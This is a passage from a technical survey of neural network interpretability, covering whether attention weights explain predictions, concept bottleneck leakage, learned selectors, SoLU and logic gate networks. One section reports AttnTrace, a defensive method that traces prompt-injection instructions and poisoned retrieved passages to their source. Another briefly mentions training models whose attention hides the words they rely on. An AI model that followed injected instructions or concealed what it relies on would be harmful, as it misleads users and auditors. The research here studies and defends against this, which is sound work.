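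"Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often left the prediction almost unchanged, even when one word had held most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where shuffling did change the positive predictions, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the disease.

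Also in 2019, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed some of the attention weights in trained classifiers. They found that the weights often did not show which hidden states mattered most to the prediction, according to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020).

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the replacement weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, each with its own weight. The replacement weights only have to sum to 1 and reproduce the model's prediction, which for two classes depends on a single number, so 177 degrees of freedom remain. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each review, without requiring any trained model to produce them.

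Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests instead. One replaces the learned attention by equal weights for all words, to see whether the task needs attention at all. Another retrains the model from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On the diabetes task, the weights for negative cases already varied a lot. A third hands the weights to a model that sees each word in isolation, to see whether they pick out informative words. For the last, they trained a complete adversarial model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. The table gives F1 scores, with short sentences from film reviews in the SST column:

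| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

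The word-by-word model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned by itself, so the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. Most of the adversarial weights were poor guides for the word-by-word model, but the adversarial model itself worked well. On IMDb its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. It could evidently attend to uninformative words because their hidden states carried information from the informative ones.

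Both sides were partly right. A normally trained classifier tends to attend to informative words, but its weights don't establish that it used those words and not others. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this limitation for anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction, but maintain that attention can still supply a plausible one. Someone could also deliberately train a model to have misleading attention weights. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Pruthi and colleagues that lowers the attention on chosen words while the model continues to rely on them.

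Bastings and Filippova thought the debate focused on the wrong tool. A developer who wants to know which input words mattered can find out directly with saliency methods, which multiply each word's gradient by its embedding (the vector that represents it) or delete the word and measure the change in the prediction. These methods follow the whole path from input to prediction, whereas attention weights describe one point on the path. Saliency methods also have faults, such as that deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data.

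Not all of this applies to transformers. Equal weights barely hurt the recurrent classifiers' performance because the recurrent layers had already moved information between words. In a transformer only attention can do that, so the model clearly needs it. Bastings and Filippova point out that equal weights substantially hurt performance even in older translation models. A transformer also has many heads in many layers, so no single heat map corresponds to the one in the debate. The mixing problem does apply to transformers, and each further layer adds to it.

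### Accurate models that attend to the wrong part

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses a task in which the relevant part of the input is known, whereas in ordinary text nobody knows which words a correct model ought to use. Each input is a set of nine small pictures. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, which the model has to name. The other eight show other things and are irrelevant to the answer. A focus network scores the pictures, the model averages them using softmax weights, and a classifier names the object in the average. Training uses the correct answers but not the position of the relevant picture.

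The soft model was right 95% of the time, but the relevant picture had the highest weight only 80% of the time. Smaller examples show how this can happen. Suppose the focus network scores cars and planes highly but birds lower than the background. The average then contains a clear car, a clear plane or neither, and the classifier learns to output "bird" when it contains neither. In one trained example of this kind, accuracy was 100%, but the focus was correct only about 67% of the time. In another example, the classifier could identify the object from an average that weighted the pictures almost equally, so the focus network never had to improve.

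Hard attention passes a single picture to the classifier, the one with the highest score. Sparsemax is a replacement for softmax that can give weights of exactly zero. Pandey and colleagues tried both, averaging either the pictures themselves or features that the focus network had computed from them:

| Attention | Accuracy, pictures | Correct focus | Accuracy, features | Correct focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
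| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Hard | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

When the model used pictures, hard attention improved the focus by 8 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. With features, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points and did not improve the focus. Sparsemax helped only with pictures.

On a second, fully artificial dataset, Pandey and colleagues report that hard attention was 97% accurate but chose the relevant part only 12% of the time. These figures can't both be right for the task as they describe it. The background parts are independent of the answer, so a model that receives only one part, usually the wrong one, must usually guess among three classes and could be at most about 45% accurate. The 12% is therefore poor evidence against hard attention.

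Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why soft attention stops short of a clear choice. Let $a_j$ be the weight on part $x_j$, and let $p_y$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. Soft attention, hard attention and a third option, the marginal likelihood, use different training losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\log p_y\Big(\sum_j a_j x_j\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j a_j \log p_y(x_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}} = -\log \sum_j a_j\, p_y(x_j)$$

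Suppose that the relevant part has a weight of 0.6 and that there are three classes. If the classifier can still recognise the object in the blend, the soft loss can fall to zero, which leaves no gradient to increase the weight. The hard and marginal losses apply the classifier to each part separately. On a background part, it can do no better than assign the correct class a probability of 1/3, so the hard loss cannot fall below $0.4 \times \log 3 = 0.44$, and the marginal loss cannot fall below $-\log(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.31$. Both reach zero only when the relevant part has all the weight.

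Hard attention instead has problems at the start of training. With 20 parts and nearly equal initial weights, about 95% of the parts the classifier learns from are background, paired with labels unrelated to them. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore began training with soft attention and then switched to hard attention. In the table, "clear and correct" is the share of inputs on which the model gave high scores to both the relevant picture and the right answer.

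| Training | Accuracy, 5 pictures | Clear and correct | Accuracy, 20 pictures | Clear and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 75.3% | 37.1% | 65.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard | 63.3% | 37.8% | 42.1% | 1.9% |
| Soft, then hard | 76.6% | 59.0% | 66.0% | 38.2% |
| Marginal | 77.9% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 47.2% |

Marginal training did best here, but it has to run the classifier on every part. On a version with more varied pictures, soft attention alone was already much clearer, and with 20 pictures switching no longer helped.

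These tasks are simpler than language, where an answer rarely depends on one isolated part of the input. But they show that a model can be accurate without attending to the right part.

### Attention sinks and contribution weights

In large language models, the most attended token is often the first one in the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to 1, so they must go somewhere even when no token is useful. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, like token A in the first example, so attending to them adds little to the output.

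Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure what each token adds, taking account of direction as well as length. Their contribution weight is the signed share of the output that comes from token $u$:

$$c_{t,u} = \frac{o_t\cdot A_{t,u}v_u}{\lVert o_t\rVert^2} = A_{t,u}\;\frac{\lVert v_u\rVert}{\lVert o_t\rVert}\;\cos(o_t, v_u)$$

Here $v_u$ is the value vector after the head's output projection, which maps it into the space that all heads share. The shares sum to 1, but some can be negative, meaning that the token reduces the output's length. If the vector for A, the most attended token in the first example, points the opposite way from those for B and C, the output has length $-0.04 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.31$, and the shares of A, B and C are −13%, 97% and 16%.

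To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone used them to rank tokens in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, set the value vectors of some tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the rise in perplexity. If a measure tracks importance, removing high-scoring tokens should raise perplexity much more than removing low-scoring ones. They compared contribution weights with plain attention weights and with attention multiplied by the length of the value vector. Contribution weights gave the best ranking in every model and at every removal rate, and plain attention gave the worst. Adding the direction of the value vector helped more than adding its length. They left sinks out of these tests, so the result applies only to ordinary tokens.

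In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions across all tokens. Excluding the first token raised this to 45%, and attention times direction explained 83% for the same tokens. A heat map that leaves out the first token is therefore a much better guide, but it still misses more than half of the variation.

In the same paper, Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks not only absorb surplus attention but also suppress the drift that many small attention weights would otherwise add to the output. The sinks' value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers gradually scaled the first token's value vector down to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily.

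The rise in perplexity shows that the model depends on the sink's value vector, although perplexity would also rise if the vector were just a constant that later layers had adapted to. Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They found that a head's output is shortest when the sink receives somewhat less than all the attention, and they attribute this to the opposed directions. But this would happen even if the vectors were perpendicular. In their geometric model, with a sink of length 0.3 and other tokens averaging to length 1, the minimum falls at a sink weight of 0.92 if the vectors are perpendicular, compared with 0.88 if their cosine is −0.2.

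The sink also shows a limit of contribution weights. It adds little to any one output, yet the model performs worse without it. A contribution weight describes a token's share in one layer's output, but how that output affects the prediction depends on all the later layers.

### Tracing an output to its source text

Attention does better at the narrower task of finding which passage in a long prompt caused a bad output. An attacker may hide an instruction in a document or plant false passages in a database that the model searches. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of finding such text after the attack has succeeded. The simplest attention method averages the weights from the output to each passage over all heads, layers and tokens.

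Each method selects five passages, and precision is the share of these that are malicious. In MuSiQue, the attacker inserts the same instruction five times into about 11,000 words. In HotpotQA, the attacker plants five false passages, and the model reads 50 retrieved passages.

| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Precision, HotpotQA | Seconds, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
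| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Show one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| TracLLM, an earlier search method | 0.94 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Average attention far outperformed the two kinds of saliency method that Bastings and Filippova had recommended. Removing one passage fails because the other four copies still produce the same output. Wang and colleagues attribute the gradient method's failure to noise in long contexts, and saturated softmaxes could also contribute. Preferring saliency methods was reasonable advice for short texts and small classifiers, but it doesn't apply generally.

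AttnTrace corrects two faults in averaging a passage's attention weights. First, only a few tokens in a passage have informative weights. These are often full stops, where the model may be collecting information about the sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Second, similar passages split the attention between them. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, they receive identical weights, so none can exceed $1/m$, and five copies of an instruction get at most 20% each. A more effective attack can thus look less important on a heat map. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages. On average a sample contains two of the five copies, so their weights are higher.

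The strongest evidence in the paper comes from removing the passages that AttnTrace identified. With three copies of a malicious instruction in the prompt, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. After Wang and colleagues removed the five passages AttnTrace had identified, it succeeded 1% of the time. This supports the claim that those passages caused the output, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Because the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5 are not available, Wang and colleagues used those of Llama 3.1 8B instead. The method worked about as well, but those results don't show how GPT-5 processed the instruction.

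### Sparser attention

If the trouble comes from averaging, a natural remedy is to make the average more selective. Sparsemax does this by returning the list of non-negative weights, summing to 1, that lies closest to the scores. In practice it subtracts the same amount from every score and cuts off negative results, as the soft thresholding of an L1 penalty does, except that it picks the amount that makes the weights sum to 1. The 1.5-entmax function is a compromise between softmax and sparsemax:

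| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, found that recurrent classifiers lose almost no accuracy when sparse attention functions replace softmax. On IMDb, accuracy was 91.8% with softmax, 91.7% with 1.5-entmax and 91.5% with sparsemax. They judged an explanation by whether a reader, usually a simple classifier and sometimes a person, could recover the model's prediction from the selected words alone. Attention did better than gradients or deletion by this standard, and they recommend sparse attention as a simpler alternative to models that select words by random hard choices.

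Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. On IMDb, as they made attention sparser, it agreed less with the influence of each input word, as measured by gradients and by deletion. They also measured how evenly the influence on each hidden state was spread across the input words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For the recurrent model on IMDb, the score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Sparse attention selected fewer hidden states, but each still depended on much of the text.

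Meister and colleagues also write that sparser attention spreads a prediction's dependence over more words, but they report negative correlations, which would mean the opposite. Because this result is unclear, the falling agreement on IMDb is better support for their scepticism.

The two papers can both be right because they measure different things. If a classifier selects "terrible" in a bad review, a reader can easily guess that the prediction was negative, so the explanation succeeds by Treviso and Martins's standard. But the classifier may still have relied on other words whose information was already mixed into the hidden state for "terrible". An auditor usually wants to know what the model relied on, and sparse attention over mixed hidden states is little evidence of that.

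Making attention sparse in every layer of a transformer is a more promising idea, since it also limits the mixing. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, do this to models that have already finished their normal training. They add a hard gate to each pair of positions that a head could connect. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, computed from the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and the head multiplies its usual softmax weight by the gate's 0 or 1. A penalty on softmax weights alone would leave many small connections that still carry information. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target:

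| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. In GPT-2, a head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions in the 64-token training texts, so 0.22% leaves about five connections. Most positions read nothing through most heads. This can't happen with softmax or sparsemax, because their weights always sum to 1, or with keeping the $k$ largest weights at each position. Since the gated weights need not sum to 1, a head with nothing to read should not need a sink, although Draye and colleagues do not test this.

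The sparse models had smaller circuits. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer "small", whereas it took more than forty in the original.

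This is good evidence that much of ordinary attention is unnecessary for good predictions, but weaker evidence about how the original model works. Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model to stay close to the original's outputs. However, the adversarial classifiers of 2019 showed that models with the same predictions can attend to very different places. The sparse circuit explains the original only if the extra training preserved how the original computes its answers, which has to be tested separately. A developer who deploys the sparse model doesn't need this test. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

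### When to read attention, and what to report beside it

Attention weights directly show where a head reads, so an analyst can use them to describe the head itself. For example, an analyst can say that a head attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, if that pattern holds across many texts. To show that this behaviour matters for an output, the analyst also needs activation patching.

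Attention weights are also useful for shortlisting passages or tokens. The analyst should then remove the shortlisted items, taking out all copies of a passage together, and report how the output changes. For a single head, the analyst should report signed contribution weights alongside the attention weights, and list attention sinks separately so that they don't obscure the other weights.

Small softmax weights are poor evidence that a model ignored something. In the first example, a token with a weight of 0.15 supplied most of the output. An exact zero from sparsemax or a closed gate is stronger evidence because it proves that the head received nothing from that position. But the same information may still have arrived through another head, or through another position that already contained it. An auditor who needs to show that a hiring model ignores applicants' names should change the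 names and compare the decisions.

For a small classifier with one attention layer, scoring the model with equal attention weights shows whether the learned weights affect its performance, and retraining it a few times shows how stable those weights are. For a model post-trained to be sparse, a report should give the loss before and after that training and say which of the two models the circuit describes.

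## Building a readable gate or concept layer into a model

Developers can build a model whose intermediate choices people can read directly, rather than interpret a finished one. These choices might be a list of named concepts or a mask over the input. Developers usually keep them continuous so that gradient descent can train them. A reader then sees "concept present", while the next part of the model receives a value such as 0.6 or 0.9.

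### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model answers in two steps. A concept predictor estimates which named concepts apply to the input, and a label predictor then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. In a standard collection of bird photographs, 112 concepts describe features such as beak shape and plumage colour, and the answer is one of 200 species. If the model misses the red plumage in a photograph, a birdwatcher can get a new answer by setting that concept to "present", a correction researchers call an intervention.

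Developers can train the label predictor on the true concepts, train it afterwards on the concept predictor's outputs, or train both parts together. Most models pass the concepts on as probabilities, which allows leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the soft concepts $\hat c$ add to the hard concepts $c$:

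$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

The entropy $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose a concept is present in every input of a group, and half the inputs have label A and half have label B. The concept predictor outputs 0.9 for every A and 0.6 for every B. Both values round to "present", so the hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. The soft value determines the label, leaving 0 bits, so the leakage is 1 bit. Someone who reads only "concept present" cannot see why the model gives two answers.

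### Accurate answers from uninformative concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept predictor to recognise fours and fives in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. A second network then predicted from these two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. Both concepts were always absent, so its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

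The concept predictor had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. But its score for "is a four" depended on how far an image was from the boundary between fours and other digits, so the score also indicated where the image lay among all the digits. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training the concept predictor first, without task labels, therefore doesn't prevent leakage.

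*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows the same mechanism with four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "above zero", and the clusters' labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But if the concept score is the sigmoid of the height, the clusters get scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a label predictor can tell all four apart and predict every label correctly.

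The table gives the accuracy of a simple label predictor on this dataset and three variants, where guessing gives about 0.5:

| Relation of concept to label | Soft concepts | Hard concepts | Averaged hard votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
| Concept never present | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Concept slightly ambiguous for one label | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.595 |
| Concept impossible to determine for one label | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |

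Hard concepts removed the leakage in the first two rows, but in the last row they also removed useful information. In that row, uncertainty about the concept is evidence for one of the labels, and rounding discards it. The leakage formula doesn't distinguish this legitimate use of uncertainty from a hidden code.

The last column shows the remedy Lockhart and colleagues propose. They randomly switch off some of the concept predictor's neurons, repeat the prediction many times, round each result and average the rounded results. When the predictor is confident, the rounded results agree and the average is 0 or 1. Averaging the unrounded predictions instead left most of the leakage in place, with an accuracy of 0.837 in the first row. But the average of the rounded results is still a soft value. For inputs near the boundary, it could vary with their distance from the boundary and leak in the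 same way. The clusters in the first two rows are probably too far from the boundary to show this.

Joint training makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the label is whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but gave the model concepts for only the first two numbers. A network that received the true yes-or-no values of those concepts had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't solve this, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept.

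Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why this matters for interventions. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade value. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that hidden signal.

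### Whether hard concepts can leak

Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding may not be enough. They defined meaningless concepts by drawing random dividing lines through the space of digit images, and found that even a modest number of these concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. Ten yes-or-no values can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of inputs, and a label predictor can learn the most common label of each group.

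Parisini and colleagues, in contrast, treat hard models as free of leakage by definition. This is correct under the formula above, since a rounded value contains no information beyond itself. But zero leakage shows only that the label predictor receives no more than the printed concepts. It could still use them as an identification code rather than for their meaning.

How the developer trains the model also matters. Parisini and colleagues reserve the term "hard" for models whose concept predictor and label predictor train independently. If a developer used a straight-through estimator to train rounded concepts jointly with the task, the concept predictor could learn to make mistakes that help the label predictor. For example, it could mark one of two similar songbird species as having webbed feet. This would barely affect its average accuracy on concepts but would let the label predictor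 distinguish the two species.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage may not show up in accuracy scores at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on the same artificial data. The first passed its concepts to the label predictor as probabilities, and the second passed them as logits. Both identified over 99% of concepts and 99% of labels correctly. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts. The second did 30 percentage points worse because its label predictor relied on information that the true concepts do not contain.

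They propose two scores that detect this without interventions. The concepts-task leakage score compares how much a learned concept and the true concept each reveal about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the example with 0.9 and 0.6, the soft value carries 1 bit of information and the true concept carries none, so the score is 1. The interconcept leakage score makes a similar comparison for the information each concept carries about the others. Across eight datasets, the first score's correlation with the accuracy lost under intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Weighting the concepts more heavily in joint training reduced leakage, though less with logits than with probabilities, and never removed it.

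Both scores measure concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information encoded jointly in several values. Suppose two concepts, when present, each take the value 0.6 or 0.9 at random, and the label depends on whether the values match. Neither value alone gives any information about the label or the other concept, so both scores would be zero, even though the two values together determine the label.

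Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to locate leakage. They train a tree to predict the label from hard concepts, then check whether the soft values allow a further split at each leaf. Each side of the new split must meet the original tree's minimum number of examples, so the split can't succeed just by dividing the data more finely. If a leaf holds 50 examples of A and 50 of B, and splitting the soft value at 0.75 separates them perfectly, the soft value leaks 1 bit there. The auditor learns which group of inputs is affected and which concept carries the extra information.

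### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make most concept models useless. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A list without "has scales", for example, may not be enough to recognise a reptile. The label predictor then needs other information from the input to be accurate.

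Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. It has to supply what the concepts leave out, and it has to stay separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, the developer adds a loss term for the model's errors after setting every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y \mid \hat c \text{ with all concepts set to } c)\big]$$

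The main test compared two models on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. One had 500 unlabelled units alongside the concepts and was trained with the new loss term. The other was a conventional model without those units, and its label predictor had learned from true concepts.

| | With 500 extra units | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

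The first model also responded well to interventions. For each species, the five units to which it gave the largest weights included, on average, 4.3 of the concepts-only model's top five. Without the new loss term, the overlap was 2.0. Two training runs of the concepts-only model overlapped about as much as the two models did with the loss term, at 4.5 units.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to spoil interventions, but the evidence about explanations is weaker. Similar top weights show that the model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but not how much the other 500 units contribute together. The gain of 26 percentage points has to come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a concepts-only model cannot fully explain its predictions either. Still, someone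 who reads the concepts-only model's concept values has seen everything the label predictor received. An auditor checking that a model ignores a patient's ethnicity would also need to examine the extra units.

The experiment gives more support to carrying unnamed information in a separate, labelled channel than to hiding it in concept values. An auditor can switch off 500 separate units and measure how much accuracy drops, but can't do this when the information lies in the difference between a concept value of 0.6 and one of 0.9.

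### Selectors that encode the answer

A learned selector explains a prediction by choosing part of the input. For each image, the selector network keeps a few pixels and hides the rest, and a second network, the predictor, answers from the kept pixels. Developers train the two together and limit how many pixels the selector may keep. The kept pixels are supposed to be the ones that matter for the prediction.

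In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) set one such method, L2X, to keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit. The predictor still identified 96% of the digits correctly. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, and an image with 784 pixels gives more than enough choices to distinguish ten digits. The pixel's brightness can't explain the accuracy, because a pixel that is either dark or light can support at most two different guesses, which would be right for about 20% of digits.

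Rounding the masks to zeros and ones leaves the code intact, because the code lies in which pixels the selector keeps. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, an optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. Training a new predictor on the selected pixels, a common check, also misses the problem, because the new predictor can learn the same code.

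Selectors can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart damage determines whether doctors should look at heart imaging or a chest X-ray. A selector can use the blood test to choose the appropriate image and then keep only that image, so the explanation omits the test. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, jointly trained selectors kept the feature on only 24% to 62% of inputs, although it mattered on all of them.

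The remedy is to train the predictor on random masks, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept whatever the input is. The choice of features then carries no message, and the predictor has to learn from their values. Jethani and colleagues use this both to train a selector, REAL-X, and to test any selector, by giving its selections to a predictor trained on random masks:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the test predictor |
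|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly, so the difference between them comes from the random masks. The test somewhat favours REAL-X, which trained with the same kind of predictor that the test uses. But a separate comparison supports the result. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, shown in random order, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08.

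On the digits, REAL-X is 4 percentage points less accurate than a network that sees every pixel, which reaches 97.8%. On one artificial dataset, about 11% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% for BASE-X.

### Softmax linear units

Some designs try to make a language model's ordinary neurons readable instead of adding a layer of named concepts. Single neurons are hard to read, probably because the model stores more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced an activation function, SoLU, that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

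$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The function makes a strong neuron suppress weaker ones, so inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). It preserves a feature on one neuron but shrinks a feature spread over several.

By itself, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret but reduced performance to that of a model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and rescales them to a standard size. They later concluded that this may have undone part of the competition. A small example with four neurons shows how:

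| Feature | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| Spread over two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread feature's largest value is about a tenth of the single-neuron feature's, but normalisation then rescales the two activation vectors to the same length. A researcher who looks at the values before normalisation would probably dismiss the spread feature as noise, although the next layer receives it at full size.

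To measure readability, evaluators looked at about 20 text snippets on which a neuron was most active, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% with 64 layers. Models of every size performed about as well with SoLU as without it.

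These figures apply only to strong activations. When one researcher sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron for "left" and "right", weak activations after normalisation were much more often unrelated to those words. He knew which stage each activation came from, so the comparison was not blind, but the difference was large. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly when a design directly encourages those activations to be clean.

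More recent work also questions how much ordinary neurons need such a change. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE latents, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. A sparse description makes circuits easier to find, but it isn't necessarily readable.

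### Logic gate networks

In a concept model, it takes extra experiments to separate leakage from useful uncertainty. Logic gate networks allow a more direct measurement, because researchers can run the same trained network in soft and hard form and compare the accuracy. The weights in each unit's mixture of the 16 Boolean operations $h_i$ come from a softmax over adjustable numbers $z_i$:

$$f(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}\; h_i(a,b)$$

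During training, smooth formulas replace the operations. For example, $a \cdot b$ replaces "A and B".

Rounding leaves each unit with one operation instead of 16 and turns its inputs into 0 or 1. The change in inputs can alter the output even of a unit that has put all its weight on one operation. For example, "and" gives 0.49 with soft inputs of 0.7 and 0.7, but 1 if both inputs round to 1. Gerlach credits this distinction to Kim (2026), who calls the first part the selection gap and the second the computation gap.

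*Mind the Gap* measured the total discretisation gap on CIFAR-10 with networks of 12 layers and 256,000 units per layer. Rounding a conventionally trained network lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. About half of the units still had their weight spread across operations nearly as widely as at the start of training. The paper's remedy adds Gumbel noise to the weights, uses only the operation with the highest resulting weight in the forward pass, and takes the gradient from the soft mixture. This reduced the gap by 98%, left no units with such widely spread weights, and reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster.

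Most of the speed came from the noise, not the hard choice. Training with noise and a soft forward pass converged slightly faster than with the hard choice, but the gap was larger. The temperature also needs tuning. At 0.25, the network came within 1 percentage point of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps. At 1, this took 918,000 steps. At 2, the best accuracy was only 49%, compared with 57% or 58% at moderate settings.

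Hard choices can also leave some gates without gradient updates, so they never learn. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) addresses this with two temperatures, a low one that makes the forward choice nearly definite and a high one that spreads the gradient over all 16 operations. The resulting networks used the operations more evenly than those from other methods. Using them evenly isn't a goal in itself, though, since a task may need only a few.

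Closing the gap does not make the hard network the best one available, as Gerlach's proof about nearly certain units shows. In September 2026, Gerlach tried to find a better rule than keeping the most probable operation, by estimating how the loss would change if unit $i$ switched from its soft output $a_i$ to the output $a_{i,k}$ of operation $k$:

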